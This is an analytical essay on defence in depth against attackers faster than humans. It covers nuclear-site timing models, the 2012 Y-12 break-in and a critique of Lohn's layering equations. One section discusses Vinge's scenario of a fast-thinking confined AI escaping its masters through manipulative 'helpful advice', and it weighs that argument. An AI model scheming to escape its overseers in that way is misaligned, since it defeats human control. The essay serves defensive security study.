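# Layered defences against attackers faster and more capable than humans

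## What layered defence is and what a faster attacker changes

Layered defence, or defence in depth, puts several protective measures between an attacker and a target, so that the failure of one measure is not enough to lose the target. Each measure that the attacker must defeat or go around is a *layer*. Examples include a fence, a guard, a password, a firewall (a filter on network traffic) and a rule that two people must approve a payment. Engineers use the same idea against accidents, such as those caused by a stuck valve or a tired operator.

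The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the First World War, when the French and German armies backed their front lines with a deep system of connected trenches and strong points, though castle builders had long set one wall inside another. In *Defense in Depth*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency's historian Thomas Wellock follows the phrase from there into reactor safety. Those in charge of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, feared an explosive release of radiation and set up "lines of defense" against it: trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor. "Defense in depth" seems to have entered the nuclear vocabulary in 1958, also at Hanford, and in 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission applied it to civilian reactors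 in a letter to Congress. Computer security later adopted both the phrase and the practice. Andrew Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, a short mathematical paper from the RAND Corporation, describes the practice as nearly universal because no cyber defence is perfect.

### Accidents and opponents

Reactor designers want layers of defence because their knowledge is imperfect. As Drouin (2016) explains in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, planners try to think of every accident, but the unexpected can still happen, and even an accident they foresaw may not unfold as they planned for. She illustrates three principles with pumps. Redundancy means having several pumps where one would do. Independence means giving each pump its own pipes and compartment. Diversity means driving one pump with a motor and another with steam, so that a single kind of fault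 does not stop them all.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and offers a way to calculate it. If layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities that each layer misses it. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would then let through one in a thousand. But if all three depend on the same administrator's account, an attacker who steals that account bypasses them all, so the chance of a breach is at least the chance of the account being stolen.

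This is *correlated failure*, in which layers fail together because they share a weakness. Accidents cause it too, as when a flood disables every pump at once, but they hit a shared weakness only by chance, while an opponent looks for one. The pumps in Drouin's example have separate pipes but draw on one water tank, so a saboteur with the plans would start with the tank.

In his foreword to *Security Engineering*, Bruce Schneier contrasts "Murphy's computer", which must work despite random errors, with "Satan's computer", where an intelligent adversary repeatedly makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time. The image comes from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*, which discusses cryptographic protocols, the exchanges by which machines identify users and authenticate transactions. Such a protocol may consist of only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding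 bugs in well-known protocols years after publication, because the opponent could alter messages at will.

Methods that protect against accidental faults therefore do not automatically protect against attackers. Byzantine fault tolerance, for example, runs several copies of a system so that the whole still works when some copies behave arbitrarily. *Schneider on Security* rejects as oversimplified the argument that this also protects against attacks because arbitrary behaviour includes malicious behaviour. One problem is that identical copies contain identical flaws, so a single *zero-day*, a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker has a fix, may compromise all of them.

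After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might produce less security. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three mechanisms, which are "common-mode error" (the extra guard may be the thief's accomplice and undo the others' work), "social shirking" (each guard leaves the watching to the others) and "overcompensation" (people who feel safer take more risks). Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simple security force supported two of the three. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn agreed with Sagan that guards, unlike spare parts, affect each other's performance. A second guard can still be useful, but these effects make the number of layers a poor measure of protection.

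### Blockade and delay

Lohn distinguishes two strategies for layered defence. In a *blockade strategy*, the defender aims to put up enough layers that no attacker gets through all of them. In a *delay strategy*, the defender expects the layers to fail eventually, but to hold long enough for the defender to find and remove the attacker. The same password can serve either strategy, but it is measured by how likely an attacker is to guess or bypass it in a blockade, and by how long that takes in a delay strategy.

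*Detection time* runs from the start of an intrusion until the defender notices it, and *response time* runs from then until the defender stops the attacker. In computer networks, *breakout time* runs from the first entry until the attacker moves to a second machine. It matters because one infected machine is far easier to clean up than forty. A delay strategy works only while the attacker needs longer to reach the goal than detection and response take together. Suppose a burglar needs thirty minutes to open a safe, an alarm rings one minute after the break-in, and the police arrive ten minutes after that. The police stop the burglar after eleven minutes, before the safe is open. With a tool that opens the safe in three minutes, the burglar succeeds even though the alarm and the police are as fast as before.

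Adding more layers makes a defence more expensive but, as Lohn remarks, still imperfect. His later paper, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026), adds that layers can slow down digital processes and annoy users, which limits how many an organisation can bear. Each added security product is also more software to inspect for flaws. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to keep protection mechanisms as small and simple as possible, because a flaw that opens an unwanted way in does not show up in normal use. Normal users do not try improper routes, so somebody has to find the flaw by reading the software line by line, which is feasible only if there is not much of it.

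### Friction, enforced delay and hard barriers

Whether a layer survives a faster attacker depends mostly on where its protection comes from.

*Friction* is protection that comes only from the labour, skill or patience an attack requires. An ordinary front-door lock is friction because anyone with picks and enough practice can open it, but most burglars don't bother. Saltzer and Schroeder described a related, earlier idea called "work factor", the principle that stronger measures make more work for the attacker. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, they saw it as a principle familiar from physical security that applied only imperfectly to computers.

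*Enforced delay* is a wait set by a clock, a quota or a physical limit, which an attacker cannot shorten with more skill or faster thinking. For example, the time lock on a bank vault keeps the door shut until morning, even for someone who knows the combination. Lohn mentions several related measures in computing: locking an account, throttling data transfers, and requiring a person's approval before a risky action. Human approval fits the definition less well than the others because an attacker can persuade the person to give it.

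A *hard barrier* rules out a class of actions however much effort the attacker makes, as long as its assumptions hold. A shop that takes its cash to the bank every evening cannot lose that cash to a night burglar, assuming someone actually made the trip. In computing, the standard example is the "air gap", which means keeping a machine off the internet, with no wired or wireless connection to it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the experts it interviewed that November did not think the AI agents of the time could hack the hardest targets, which are often air-gapped. But the Iranian nuclear sites that the Stuxnet virus attacked, which the article uses as an example, were air-gapped too. The gap ruled out an attack over the internet, but someone could still carry the code in.

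Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on hard barriers, mechanisms that are "logically impossible to defeat", may breed false confidence in the system as a whole. Layering can breed the same confidence without any hard barrier, because people use each layer to excuse weaknesses in the others. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems* describes how the NRC let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running with known safety problems because it judged that an accident involving the weakness was unlikely or that a backup system would probably reduce the harm. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought this reasoning would have been sound for either problem alone, but the plant had both.

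Real layers often combine these properties. There are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight random lower-case letters. An attacker who has stolen the file of scrambled passwords can test ten billion guesses a second on a private machine and finish the whole search in 21 seconds, so the password is only friction. If the attacker has to guess at the login page, and the account allows only ten tries an hour before locking, the same search takes more than two million years because of the enforced delay. A random 128-bit key would take about ten trillion years to search even at a billion billion guesses a second. That makes it a hard barrier for every practical purpose, provided the key is truly random and nobody has left a copy where the attacker can find it.

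### The weakly superhuman attacker

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is a well-known source for the idea of an adversary whose main advantage is speed. In it, Vinge argued against Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked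 whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight.

His argument against confinement is weaker than he makes it sound. If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its masters, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds of outside time, so it can spend decades preparing each message. But when the masters take one minute to reply, the prisoner waits almost two years. Its speed gives it more time to prepare but no extra exchanges with the masters. Whether it escapes depends on how many exchanges they allow and how easily they are fooled.

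For layered defence, a *weakly superhuman attacker* is one that works much faster than people and is somewhat better than human experts, but cannot break sound mathematics or physics. It goes somewhat beyond Vinge's fast thinker.

AI systems in 2026 fit this description in part. Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, highlights two disclosures by the AI company Anthropic. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model against roughly thirty targets, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. In April 2026 it reported that another model, Mythos, had autonomously found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, in every major operating system and browser. Both are the company's own accounts. The first is evidence of speed and scale, and the second of skill, at least in finding flaws. Other skills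 looked less consistent in February 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, still described AI abilities as "jagged", with leading systems struggling to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. That report predates the Mythos disclosure, so it is best read as a minimum estimate of AI abilities. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because it is good at detection and poor at deception. If he is right, an AI attacker could be superhuman at finding flaws and mediocre at tasks that require deceiving people.

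The attacker's advantage consists of speed per step, number of parallel attempts and skill per step, and each weakens different layers of defence.

Completing each step faster reduces friction, at least the part that consists of labour, and uses up the time that a delay strategy depends on. It does little against enforced delay. Lohn points out that the pace of much of an attack already doesn't depend on how fast the attacker thinks. A fraudulent email works only when someone falls for it, stolen files leave at the bandwidth of the network, and a hard drive encrypts at the same speed whether a human or an AI gives the command. Attackers also often go slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alerts.

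Parallel attempts help only if they differ. Worms and botnets (networks of hijacked machines) already attack in huge numbers, but they repeat the same technique, so a defence that holds against one attempt typically holds against all of them. Lohn worries that AI could supply the variety. An attacker can also get around a delay enforced separately on each account by targeting many accounts at once. Ten guesses an hour is very few against one account, but an attacker with a list of a million accounts gets ten million guesses an hour and can try the most common passwords on every one. A limit on total guesses across all accounts would stop this, and so much activity gives the defender more chances to notice the attack.

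An attacker with more skill per step is more likely to get through any given layer. Skill is also the main threat to hard barriers, because a skilled attacker looks for a false assumption instead of attacking the mathematics. The defenders may have assumed, for example, that no connection was left in place or that a key was random. A skilled attacker is also better at finding weaknesses that layers share. Speed can provide some of this skill, as Vinge's prisoner illustrates, because a fast attacker has time to study before each move.

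Lohn has reached different conclusions about what this means for layering. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), a notice from his research centre at Georgetown University, summarises an article in which he warned that defence in depth was breaking down against adaptive, large-scale attackers. In his equations five months later, small increases in the number or quality of layers offset exponential growth in independent attacks. The two positions can be reconciled because the equations assume that layers fail independently, and an adaptive attacker is the one most likely to find where they don't.

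## The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear site: detection, delay and response

Designers of nuclear sites have used and quantified a delay strategy against human intruders since at least the 1970s. They treat a site as a series of rings around a target, such as a store of uranium or a pump whose destruction would cause an accident. Sensors detect an intruder crossing the rings, barriers slow the intruder down, and armed guards respond. In July 2012 three peace activists cut their way through such defences at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site, to the country's main storehouse for bomb-grade uranium.

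### The timing rule

Much of the method comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) explains it step by step. Guards can interrupt an attack only if the intruder needs more time to finish after a sensor detects them than the guards need to respond. The response time starts with the sensor's signal and includes judging whether the alarm is real, calling the guards, fetching weapons, driving to the spot and getting enough people into position.

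Delay before detection therefore does not help the defender, except perhaps as a deterrent. A steel door that takes an hour to cut gives the guards an hour to respond if the first sensor is in front of it, but if that sensor is behind the door, nobody is on the way while the intruders cut.

The *critical detection point* is the last sensor on the intruder's route at which the remaining delay still exceeds the response time. If the first alarm comes after that point, the guards will arrive too late to stop the attack. A sensible intruder therefore concentrates on avoiding detection until the critical detection point and on speed after it.

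The *probability of interruption* is the chance that at least one sensor detects the intruder at or before that point. If the sensors work independently and detect with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on up to Pₖ at the critical detection point, then

P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₖ).

Each of these probabilities is the chance that the sensor picks up the intruder, the signal gets through, and someone correctly judges the intrusion to be real. If a sensor picks up 95 percent of intruders but the person at the screen dismisses half of its alarms, the chance of detection is below 50 percent.

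Guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight. The standard measure of a site's effectiveness is therefore the probability of interruption multiplied by the *probability of neutralisation*, the chance that guards who confront the intruders will kill, capture or repel them. The course teaches this method because it is simple, though its slides call it "now-discredited". One problem is that the outcome of a fight depends on when and where the guards arrive, and a single average leaves this out. US analysts instead work out detailed attack scenarios and test them with simulations and mock battles.

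### A worked example

Bennett (1977), in *EASI* (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), turned the timing rule into a calculation short enough for a programmable pocket calculator. For a single route to the target, the analyst enters the delays, the chances of detection, the chance that an alarm reaches the guards, and the response time. The calculation gives the probability of interruption, a measure researchers still use. Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, for example, estimated it by simulating attacks along many routes.

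The training course works through a route with five barriers, using a simplified version of EASI in which all times are fixed. A saboteur wants to destroy a pump, and the guards need 120 seconds to respond. Each sensor can detect the saboteur only at the moment he finishes crossing its barrier. The last column below adds an attacker who crosses every barrier ten times faster.

| Barrier | Delay | Chance of detection | Time left after detection | Time left, attacker ten times faster |
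|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 6 s | 0.1 | 308 s | 30.8 s |
| Outer door | 84 s | 0.6 | 224 s | 22.4 s |
| Wall | 120 s | 0.7 | 104 s | 10.4 s |
| Inner door | 84 s | 0.9 | 20 s | 2 s |
| Pump | 20 s | 1.0 | 0 s | 0 s |

For the ordinary saboteur, the critical detection point is the outer door. An alarm there leaves the guards 224 seconds, which is enough time to respond, but an alarm at the wall leaves only 104, which is not. The good sensors on the wall and the inner door therefore do not raise the probability of interruption, which is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4, or 64 percent. If the guards win nine fights in ten, the site's effectiveness is about 58 percent.

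In a variant of the example, the saboteur opens the outer door with a stolen badge. This takes 20 seconds instead of 84 but raises the chance of detection there to 0.9. The probability of interruption rises to 91 percent despite the shorter delay, because the lost 64 seconds came before the door alarm and would not have given responders more time after it.

All of this describes one route, but a typical site has hundreds. The course rates the whole site by the route with the lowest probability of interruption, because it assumes the attacker will find that route.

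### The same site against a faster attacker

The attacker who is ten times faster needs 31.4 seconds for the whole route. Even an alarm at the fence leaves only 30.8 seconds, and the guards need 120, so there is no critical detection point and the probability of interruption is zero. Perfect sensors would not change this, and the attacker does not need stealth.

The defence fails well before the attacker is ten times faster. An attacker 1.9 times as fast as the ordinary saboteur has less than 120 seconds of work left after the outer door, so only the weak sensor on the fence can raise the alarm in time. The probability of interruption drops from 64 to 10 percent, and at 2.6 times the ordinary speed it is zero.

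These steps are so abrupt partly because the times are fixed. The full EASI method lets them vary. With a standard deviation of 30 percent on every time, as in the course's exercises, and no lost alarms, it gives about a 71 percent chance of interrupting the ordinary saboteur, because the guards sometimes arrive soon enough after an alarm at the wall. The chance of interrupting the faster attacker is about 0.3 percent.

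Spending more on the same kinds of protection helps less against a faster attacker. The course describes an upgraded site where the guards respond in 40 seconds, the pump takes 50 seconds to destroy and the outer door has a better sensor. These upgrades raise the probability of interrupting the ordinary saboteur to 99.7 percent. If the times are treated as fixed, the probability of interrupting the faster attacker remains zero, because that attacker needs only 33.8 seconds to finish after the fence, less than the guards' response time.

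Enforced delay would work much better. Suppose the original site puts the pump in an enclosure with a time lock that stays shut for 150 seconds after someone tries to open it. If the attacker cannot cut through the enclosure sooner, an alarm at any of the first four barriers gives responders enough time to stop the attack, and the probability of interruption is about 99 percent at either speed.

### The night of July 28, 2012

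The Y-12 National Security Complex, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the main official account of the break-in.

Courthouse News identifies the intruders as Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two army veterans, Greg Boertje-Obed, 57, and Michael Walli, 63. They brought hammers, flashlights, bread, flowers and a Bible. Literary Hub's *What Happens When You Break Into America's Nuclear Bomb Factory* describes how Boertje-Obed cut the wire with $25 bolt cutters and avoided the sensor wiring he could see.

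The Inspector General's report gives no clock times, so the best timings come partly from Rice, in the Center for Public Integrity's *How an 82-year-old exposed security lapses at nuclear facilities*. She said the approach in the dark took a few hours and cutting through four fences took about 15 minutes. The Inspector General counts three fences around the uranium building, so the fourth may have stood farther out.

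Huotari (2012), in *Y-12 cameras weren't working, guards failed to react, federal letter says*, reports that the activists set off many alarms from several layers of sensors along the fence line. The Inspector General found that the guard force knew about the alarms immediately but did not promptly send anyone to look. An officer posted inside the building, next to the point of entry, checked the area with a movable camera. The rules forbade this unless the camera was locked in position, because an intruder might watch where it was pointing and avoid it. The camera showed the activists, two of whom had come through the outermost fence of the sensor zone and were cutting the next one, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. A fixed camera that covered the spot had been out of service for about six months.

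At the building the activists strung up red tape, lit candles, poured out blood and hammered on the wall. Guards heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The activists waited about 15 minutes before the first guard drove up. He stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call from a supervisor. He told investigators that he noticed the activists only when they walked up and "surrendered". He did not draw his weapon, and he let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor eventually took control.

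### How the guards lost the time they had

By Rice's figures, each fence took the activists about four minutes. The officer with the camera was checking the alarms while they cut the second of the three fences around the building. A guard who set out then would have had several minutes to reach them before they touched the wall, and another 15 while they waited beside it. The two-minute response in Sandia's example would have been fast enough. The fences worked as friction because they kept three people with hand tools busy after the alarms went off, but nobody used that time to stop them.

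In the model's terms, the sensors worked and their signals arrived, but the people assessing the alarms misjudged them. The House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013) records a hearing six weeks after the break-in, at which the subcommittee's chairman complained of "sky-high" rates of false and nuisance alarms. According to an account that Schneier quotes in *Human and Technology Failures in Nuclear Facilities*, wildlife set off the motion detectors so often that guards assumed every alarm was false.

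Detection failures are correlated when one officer watches all the sensors. The formula for the probability of interruption leaves this out because it treats the sensors as independent. If that officer dismisses every alarm on half of all nights, the site misses at least half of its intruders, however many sensors it adds. An official assessment in May 2012 had rated Y-12's probability of detecting intruders as high, but the Inspector General pointed out that the assessment covered only the alarm system.

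Management had also tolerated failures in one layer because another could cover for it. When a camera or sensor broke, the site could send an officer to look instead, and federal officials believed they could not order a repair while that substitute was in place. One official said that substitutes could become permanent to save money. Meanwhile, the guard contractor had cut the number of roving patrols and ended the nightly patrols inside the site. The first guard on the scene lost his job. *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, by the watchdog group POGO, argues that the real problem was the broken cameras and ignored alarms. The Inspector General's findings mostly support that view, though they also reflect poorly on the guard.

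The builders had dropped plans for another barrier, which the Inspector General thought would have complicated, delayed or perhaps even prevented the intrusion. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the guards were responding to the activists' hammering, which they took for the work of a maintenance crew. If that is right, a barrier that only slowed the activists would also have delayed the response, because the hammering would have started later.

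The Y-12 break-in is poor evidence about fast attackers, because the intruders were slow and the guards were slower. It does show that a real response time can be far from the planned one, and tests do not always reveal the difference. An inspector visiting Y-12 after the break-in found a security test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it, according to a later review by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General. Sandia's trainers also assumed a generous guard response time of three minutes in an exercise at a model research reactor, and noted that they used this value only to get results above zero.

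### What carries over to computers

The timing rule applies to computer networks with little change, and Lohn's delay equation is based on the same race between responders and an intruder slowed by layers of defence. The textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* lists computers and networks among its method's applications. Logs and monitoring software replace fence sensors, and a person or a program has to judge their alarms. If the first alarm goes off while the intruder is copying the last file, it comes after the critical detection point.

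The delay times carry over less well to software. Engineers can test one wall and expect the next to behave much the same, so the training course can give two minutes for a reinforced concrete wall 30 centimetres thick and ten seconds for climbing a fence. Nobody can rate software this way, because an attacker who knows of no flaw may need weeks to find one, while an attacker who already has a working method may get in within seconds. The attacker can also spend those weeks on a private copy of the software, where the defender has no sensors. The timing rule does not count this delay, because it comes before detection.

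Nuclear sites plan against a *design basis threat*, an agreed description of the attackers that the guards must be able to defeat, including how many there are. Software attackers have no natural limit on their number because, unlike human intruders, they can copy themselves. A network that interrupts 99 percent of intrusions would still have a 63 percent chance of missing at least one in a hundred independent attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, since an early alarm puts the defender on guard against the rest. But neutralisation is less final than it was at Y-12, where an arrest ended the intrusion, because deleting an attacker's program from one machine doesn't stop copies running elsewhere.

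People defending computer systems have an advantage in response, because software can cut a connection far faster than a guard can drive across a site. In practice, their speed depends largely on whether a person has to approve the action first.

Nuclear sites now have to plan for physical attacks and cyberattacks at the same time. *Effectiveness evaluation of a nuclear facility security system* (2023) modelled a physical attack on a nuclear site combined with a cyberattack on a digital part of its protection system, and found that the system became significantly less effective. If hackers can stop the sensors from raising an alarm, the walls still take as long to cut through, but the attackers do all of the cutting before they are detected.

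## Andrew Lohn's mathematical models of blockade and delay

Nobody can rate software layers the way engineers rate walls, so Lohn works with the number of layers, how often a layer fails or how long it holds on average, and the number of attackers. In his 2019 paper, he derives the basic equations for blockade and delay strategies. In his 2026 paper, listed in WEIS's *Accepted Papers* for that year's workshop on the economics of information security, he considers what happens if AI attackers can make enormous numbers of attempts that all differ. He had circulated almost the same text in April 2025, eight months before his warning in the press. Lohn offers the equations as a source of intuition, not as specifications for real defences, so they should be judged by whether that intuition is right.

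### Blockade

In the blockade model, each layer has the same probability *p* of failing against an attempt, either because the attacker breaks it or because it is irrelevant to that attack. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets through all *n* of them with probability p^n. The layers stop one attempt with probability 1 − p^n, and they stop all of *N* independent attempts with probability (1 − p^n)^N. The probability *L* of at least one breach is therefore

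L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

Giving every layer the same *p* is a conservative assumption, because unequal layers with the same average stop more attacks. For example, if one layer stops every attack and another stops none, they average 50 percent but together stop every attack.

In the main example of the 2026 paper, Lohn considers five attempts against ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time. A single attempt has about a 1 in 4,600 chance of getting through all ten, and the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.1 percent. When this chance, *L*, is small, it is close to N × p^n, so each extra layer offsets a 2.3-fold increase in attempts, and 17 extra layers offset a million-fold increase. The paper's main result is that small increases in the number of layers offset exponential increases in the number of attacks.

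More skilful attempts are much harder to offset. Suppose AI makes the five attempts good enough that each layer fails 80 percent of the time. The chance of a breach rises from 0.1 to 43 percent, and the defender needs about 39 layers to bring it back to 0.1 percent. If each layer fails 90 percent of the time, the defender needs about 81. Each added layer also offsets a smaller increase in the number of attempts. At an 80 percent failure rate, it offsets only a 1.25-fold increase, so offsetting a million-fold increase takes another 62 layers instead of 17.

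Lohn noticed in 2019 that the number of layers needed grows more and more slowly as attackers multiply, but faster and faster as the layers get weaker.

The defender could also buy fewer, harder layers. In the 2019 paper, the price of a layer is proportional to 1/(p − p_best), where p is the layer's failure rate and p_best is that of the best available layer. The price therefore rises steeply as p approaches p_best. If p_best is close to zero, the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection is to buy layers that each fail about 37 percent of the time, regardless of the number of attackers. Lohn reaches a similar answer from his graphs, a modest number of layers of medium hardness. A defender who followed this advice against human attackers would have much the same layers as in the example, and would be just as vulnerable if attackers became more skilled.

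### Layers that fail together

All of this assumes that layers fail independently. Lohn relaxed that assumption in 2019 by introducing a dependence factor *f*. Once one layer has failed, the next fails with probability f × p instead of *p*, so an attempt gets through all *n* layers with probability f^(n−1) × p^n.

With *f* = 1.5 in the example above, every layer after the first fails 64.5 percent of the time. The chance of a breach rises from 0.1 percent to about 4 percent, and the defender needs 19 layers instead of ten to bring it back down. Because no probability can exceed one, *f* cannot exceed 1/p, which is about 2.3 here. At that limit, an attacker who breaks one layer breaks all ten, as when every layer depends on the same administrator's account. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is then 94 percent.

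Attacker skill and dependence between layers are worse in combination. If attackers improve enough to defeat each layer 60 percent of the time, the chance of a breach is 3 percent with independent layers and 73 percent with f = 1.5.

The 2019 paper treats *f* as a property of the layers, but it also depends partly on the attacker when the attacker looks for shared weaknesses. A crude attacker may get past a firewall and still face an unrelated problem at the login page, while a better one looks for the management console that controls both. The same ten layers can therefore have a low *f* against one attacker and a high *f* against another, and tests with human attackers may not reveal its value against a more capable one.

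Similarity among attackers, by contrast, helps the defender. Lohn found this reassuring, since hackers form tight communities and he concluded that similarity among attackers has a stronger effect than similarity among layers. Which effect is stronger depends on the numbers. If the five attackers in the example were identical, their attempts would count as one and the chance of a breach would fall from 0.1 to 0.02 percent, a small gain compared with the loss from identical layers. But if a million independent attackers faced the same ten layers, a breach would be practically certain, and making the attackers identical would again reduce the chance to 0.02 percent.

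### Delay

Lohn gave two versions of the delay model in 2019.

In one version, each broken layer stays broken until the defender finds and repairs it. The attacker breaks layers at a steady rate, and the defender repairs them faster when there are more broken ones to find. The number of broken layers therefore rises quickly and then levels off. If the defender takes ten days to discover and repair a broken layer and the attacker takes one day to find and break the next, it levels off at ten. An eleventh layer would keep the attacker out, even though the defender is ten times slower. Several attackers add to the same pile of broken layers, so the general rule is

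number of layers > number of attackers × (time to discover and repair) / (time to break).

With fifty attackers, the defender in this example needs more than 500 layers. Lohn compares this to "whack-a-mole" and considers it untenable for organisations that face many threats. Even against one attacker, the rule gives only a minimum because it uses averages. If breaks and repairs happen at random times, a run of fast breaks or slow repairs will eventually let the attacker through all eleven layers.

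The other version is for attackers who cover their tracks, so that the defender can catch them only while they are working on a layer. Let λ be the rate of detection, for example one per hour, and τ the time that the attacker needs for each layer. If detection is equally likely at every moment, the attacker gets past one layer unnoticed with probability e^(−λτ), and past all *n* with probability

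e^(−λτn).

The product λτ compares the two sides' speeds. When it is 1, the attacker takes as long to pass a layer as the defender takes, on average, to notice an attack. The attacker then has a 0.005 percent chance of passing ten layers undetected. If the attacker works ten times faster against the same defenders, λτ falls to 0.1 and the chance of passing ten layers undetected rises to 37 percent. The defender would need 100 layers to reduce it to 0.005 percent again.

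Lohn points out that raising any one of the three quantities in the exponent by the same proportion helps the defender equally. This also allows a comparison of friction with enforced delay. If the defender notices attacks at a rate of one per hour and a fast attacker needs six minutes for each ordinary layer, a single layer with a ten-hour wait that the attacker cannot shorten protects as well as a hundred ordinary layers.

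### Speeding up both sides, or only one

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, small increases in the number or quality of layers can also compensate for "exponential speedups". However, the calculation behind this claim speeds up attack and defence by the same factor. Detection becomes a million times faster along with the attacker, so λτ and each attempt's chance of success stay the same. The only change is that attackers make a million times as many attempts per year.

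To count those attempts, one needs their average length. At each layer the defender detects the attacker, and so ends the attempt, with probability 1 − e^(−λτ). If there are many layers, an average attempt therefore reaches 1/(1 − e^(−λτ)) of them, spending a time τ on each. Over a period *T*, a group of N_a attackers makes

N = N_a × T × (1 − e^(−λτ)) / τ

attempts. Lohn's equation has e^(−λτ) where this one has 1 − e^(−λτ). It looks like a slip. He starts correctly from 1/(1 − p), where *p* is the chance that a layer fails, but then substitutes e^(−λτ) for 1 − p, although in the delay model e^(−λτ) is the counterpart of *p* itself. When λτ is 5, the defender nearly always catches the attacker at the first layer, yet his version has the average attempt covering 148 layers. The corrected equation gives 1.7 times as many attempts as his when λτ is 1, and about 9.5 times fewer when λτ is 0.1.

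The slip has little effect on his conclusion, because the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with the number of attempts. The table uses the corrected equation with the settings from one of his graphs: 1,000 attackers, a period 100,000 times as long as an ordinary attacker needs for one layer, and a 0.1 percent chance of any breach.

| Change in speed | λτ | Layers needed |
|---|---|---|
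| None | 1 | 25 |
| Both sides a million times faster | 1 | 39 |
| Only attackers twice as fast | 0.5 | 51 |
| Only attackers ten times faster | 0.1 | 253 |
| Only attackers a hundred times faster | 0.01 | 2,533 |

A defender needs more extra layers when the attacker doubles its speed relative to the defender than when both sides become a million times faster. In a separate section of the paper on differences in speed, Lohn writes that the number of layers would have to grow linearly to compensate for a loss of relative speed, which in practice means in proportion to the attacker's lead. His 2019 rule has the same property. The abstract omits this distinction between relative and equal speedups. The distinction decides the outcome when the attacker is faster than its opponents, because a defender could realistically add a few layers but not 228.

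It is unclear which row of the table applies to AI, and Lohn finds it hard to predict how AI will change relative speeds. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviewed nine arguments for an advantage to attackers and nine for an advantage to defenders, and concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that no common measure of offensive and defensive tempo is available. As a result, nobody can yet reliably estimate the ratio that matters most in the delay model.

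### Attackers who learn

In the models described so far, an attacker who fails starts again from nothing. Lohn's 2026 paper also models attackers who remember earlier attempts. In his simplest case, each layer stops the first attempt against it, but the attacker then knows how to defeat it, so *n* layers last for only 2*n* attempts.

More generally, each attempt on a layer works with probability *p*, and once the attacker has broken a layer it stays broken. The attacker fails (1 − p)/p times per layer on average, or n(1 − p)/p times in total. If the defender notices each attempt with probability *d*, Lohn puts the chance that one attacker gets all the way through unnoticed at

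(1 − d)^(n(1−p)/p).

After detecting an attacker, the defender removes it and repairs every broken layer. The chance that at least one of many attackers succeeds is calculated as in the blockade model.

His example has 15 layers that each take 20 attempts to break on average, a 5 percent chance of detection per attempt, and 100,000 attackers. Getting through all the layers involves an average of 285 failed attempts, so each attacker has about a 1 in 2.2 million chance of succeeding, and the chance of any breach is just under 5 percent. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate cuts the chance of any breach to roughly one in a hundred million. If better attackers need ten attempts per layer instead of 20, each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, and a breach is practically certain.

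Even the 5 percent figure is too low under the model's own assumptions. At each attempt, the attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaking the layer, and the defender has almost the same chance of noticing a failed attempt. Whichever happens first determines the outcome, so the attacker breaks each layer about 51 percent of the time. The chance of breaking 15 layers in a row is about 1 in 22,000. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 percent, or 87 percent if the defender can also notice successful attempts.

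Lohn's figure is about a hundred times lower per attacker because his formula makes everyone fail exactly the average number of times. Under the model's own rules the number of failures varies, and the attackers who get through are mostly lucky ones who failed far less often than that. Taking the variation into account, one attacker succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + d(1 − p)/p)^n.

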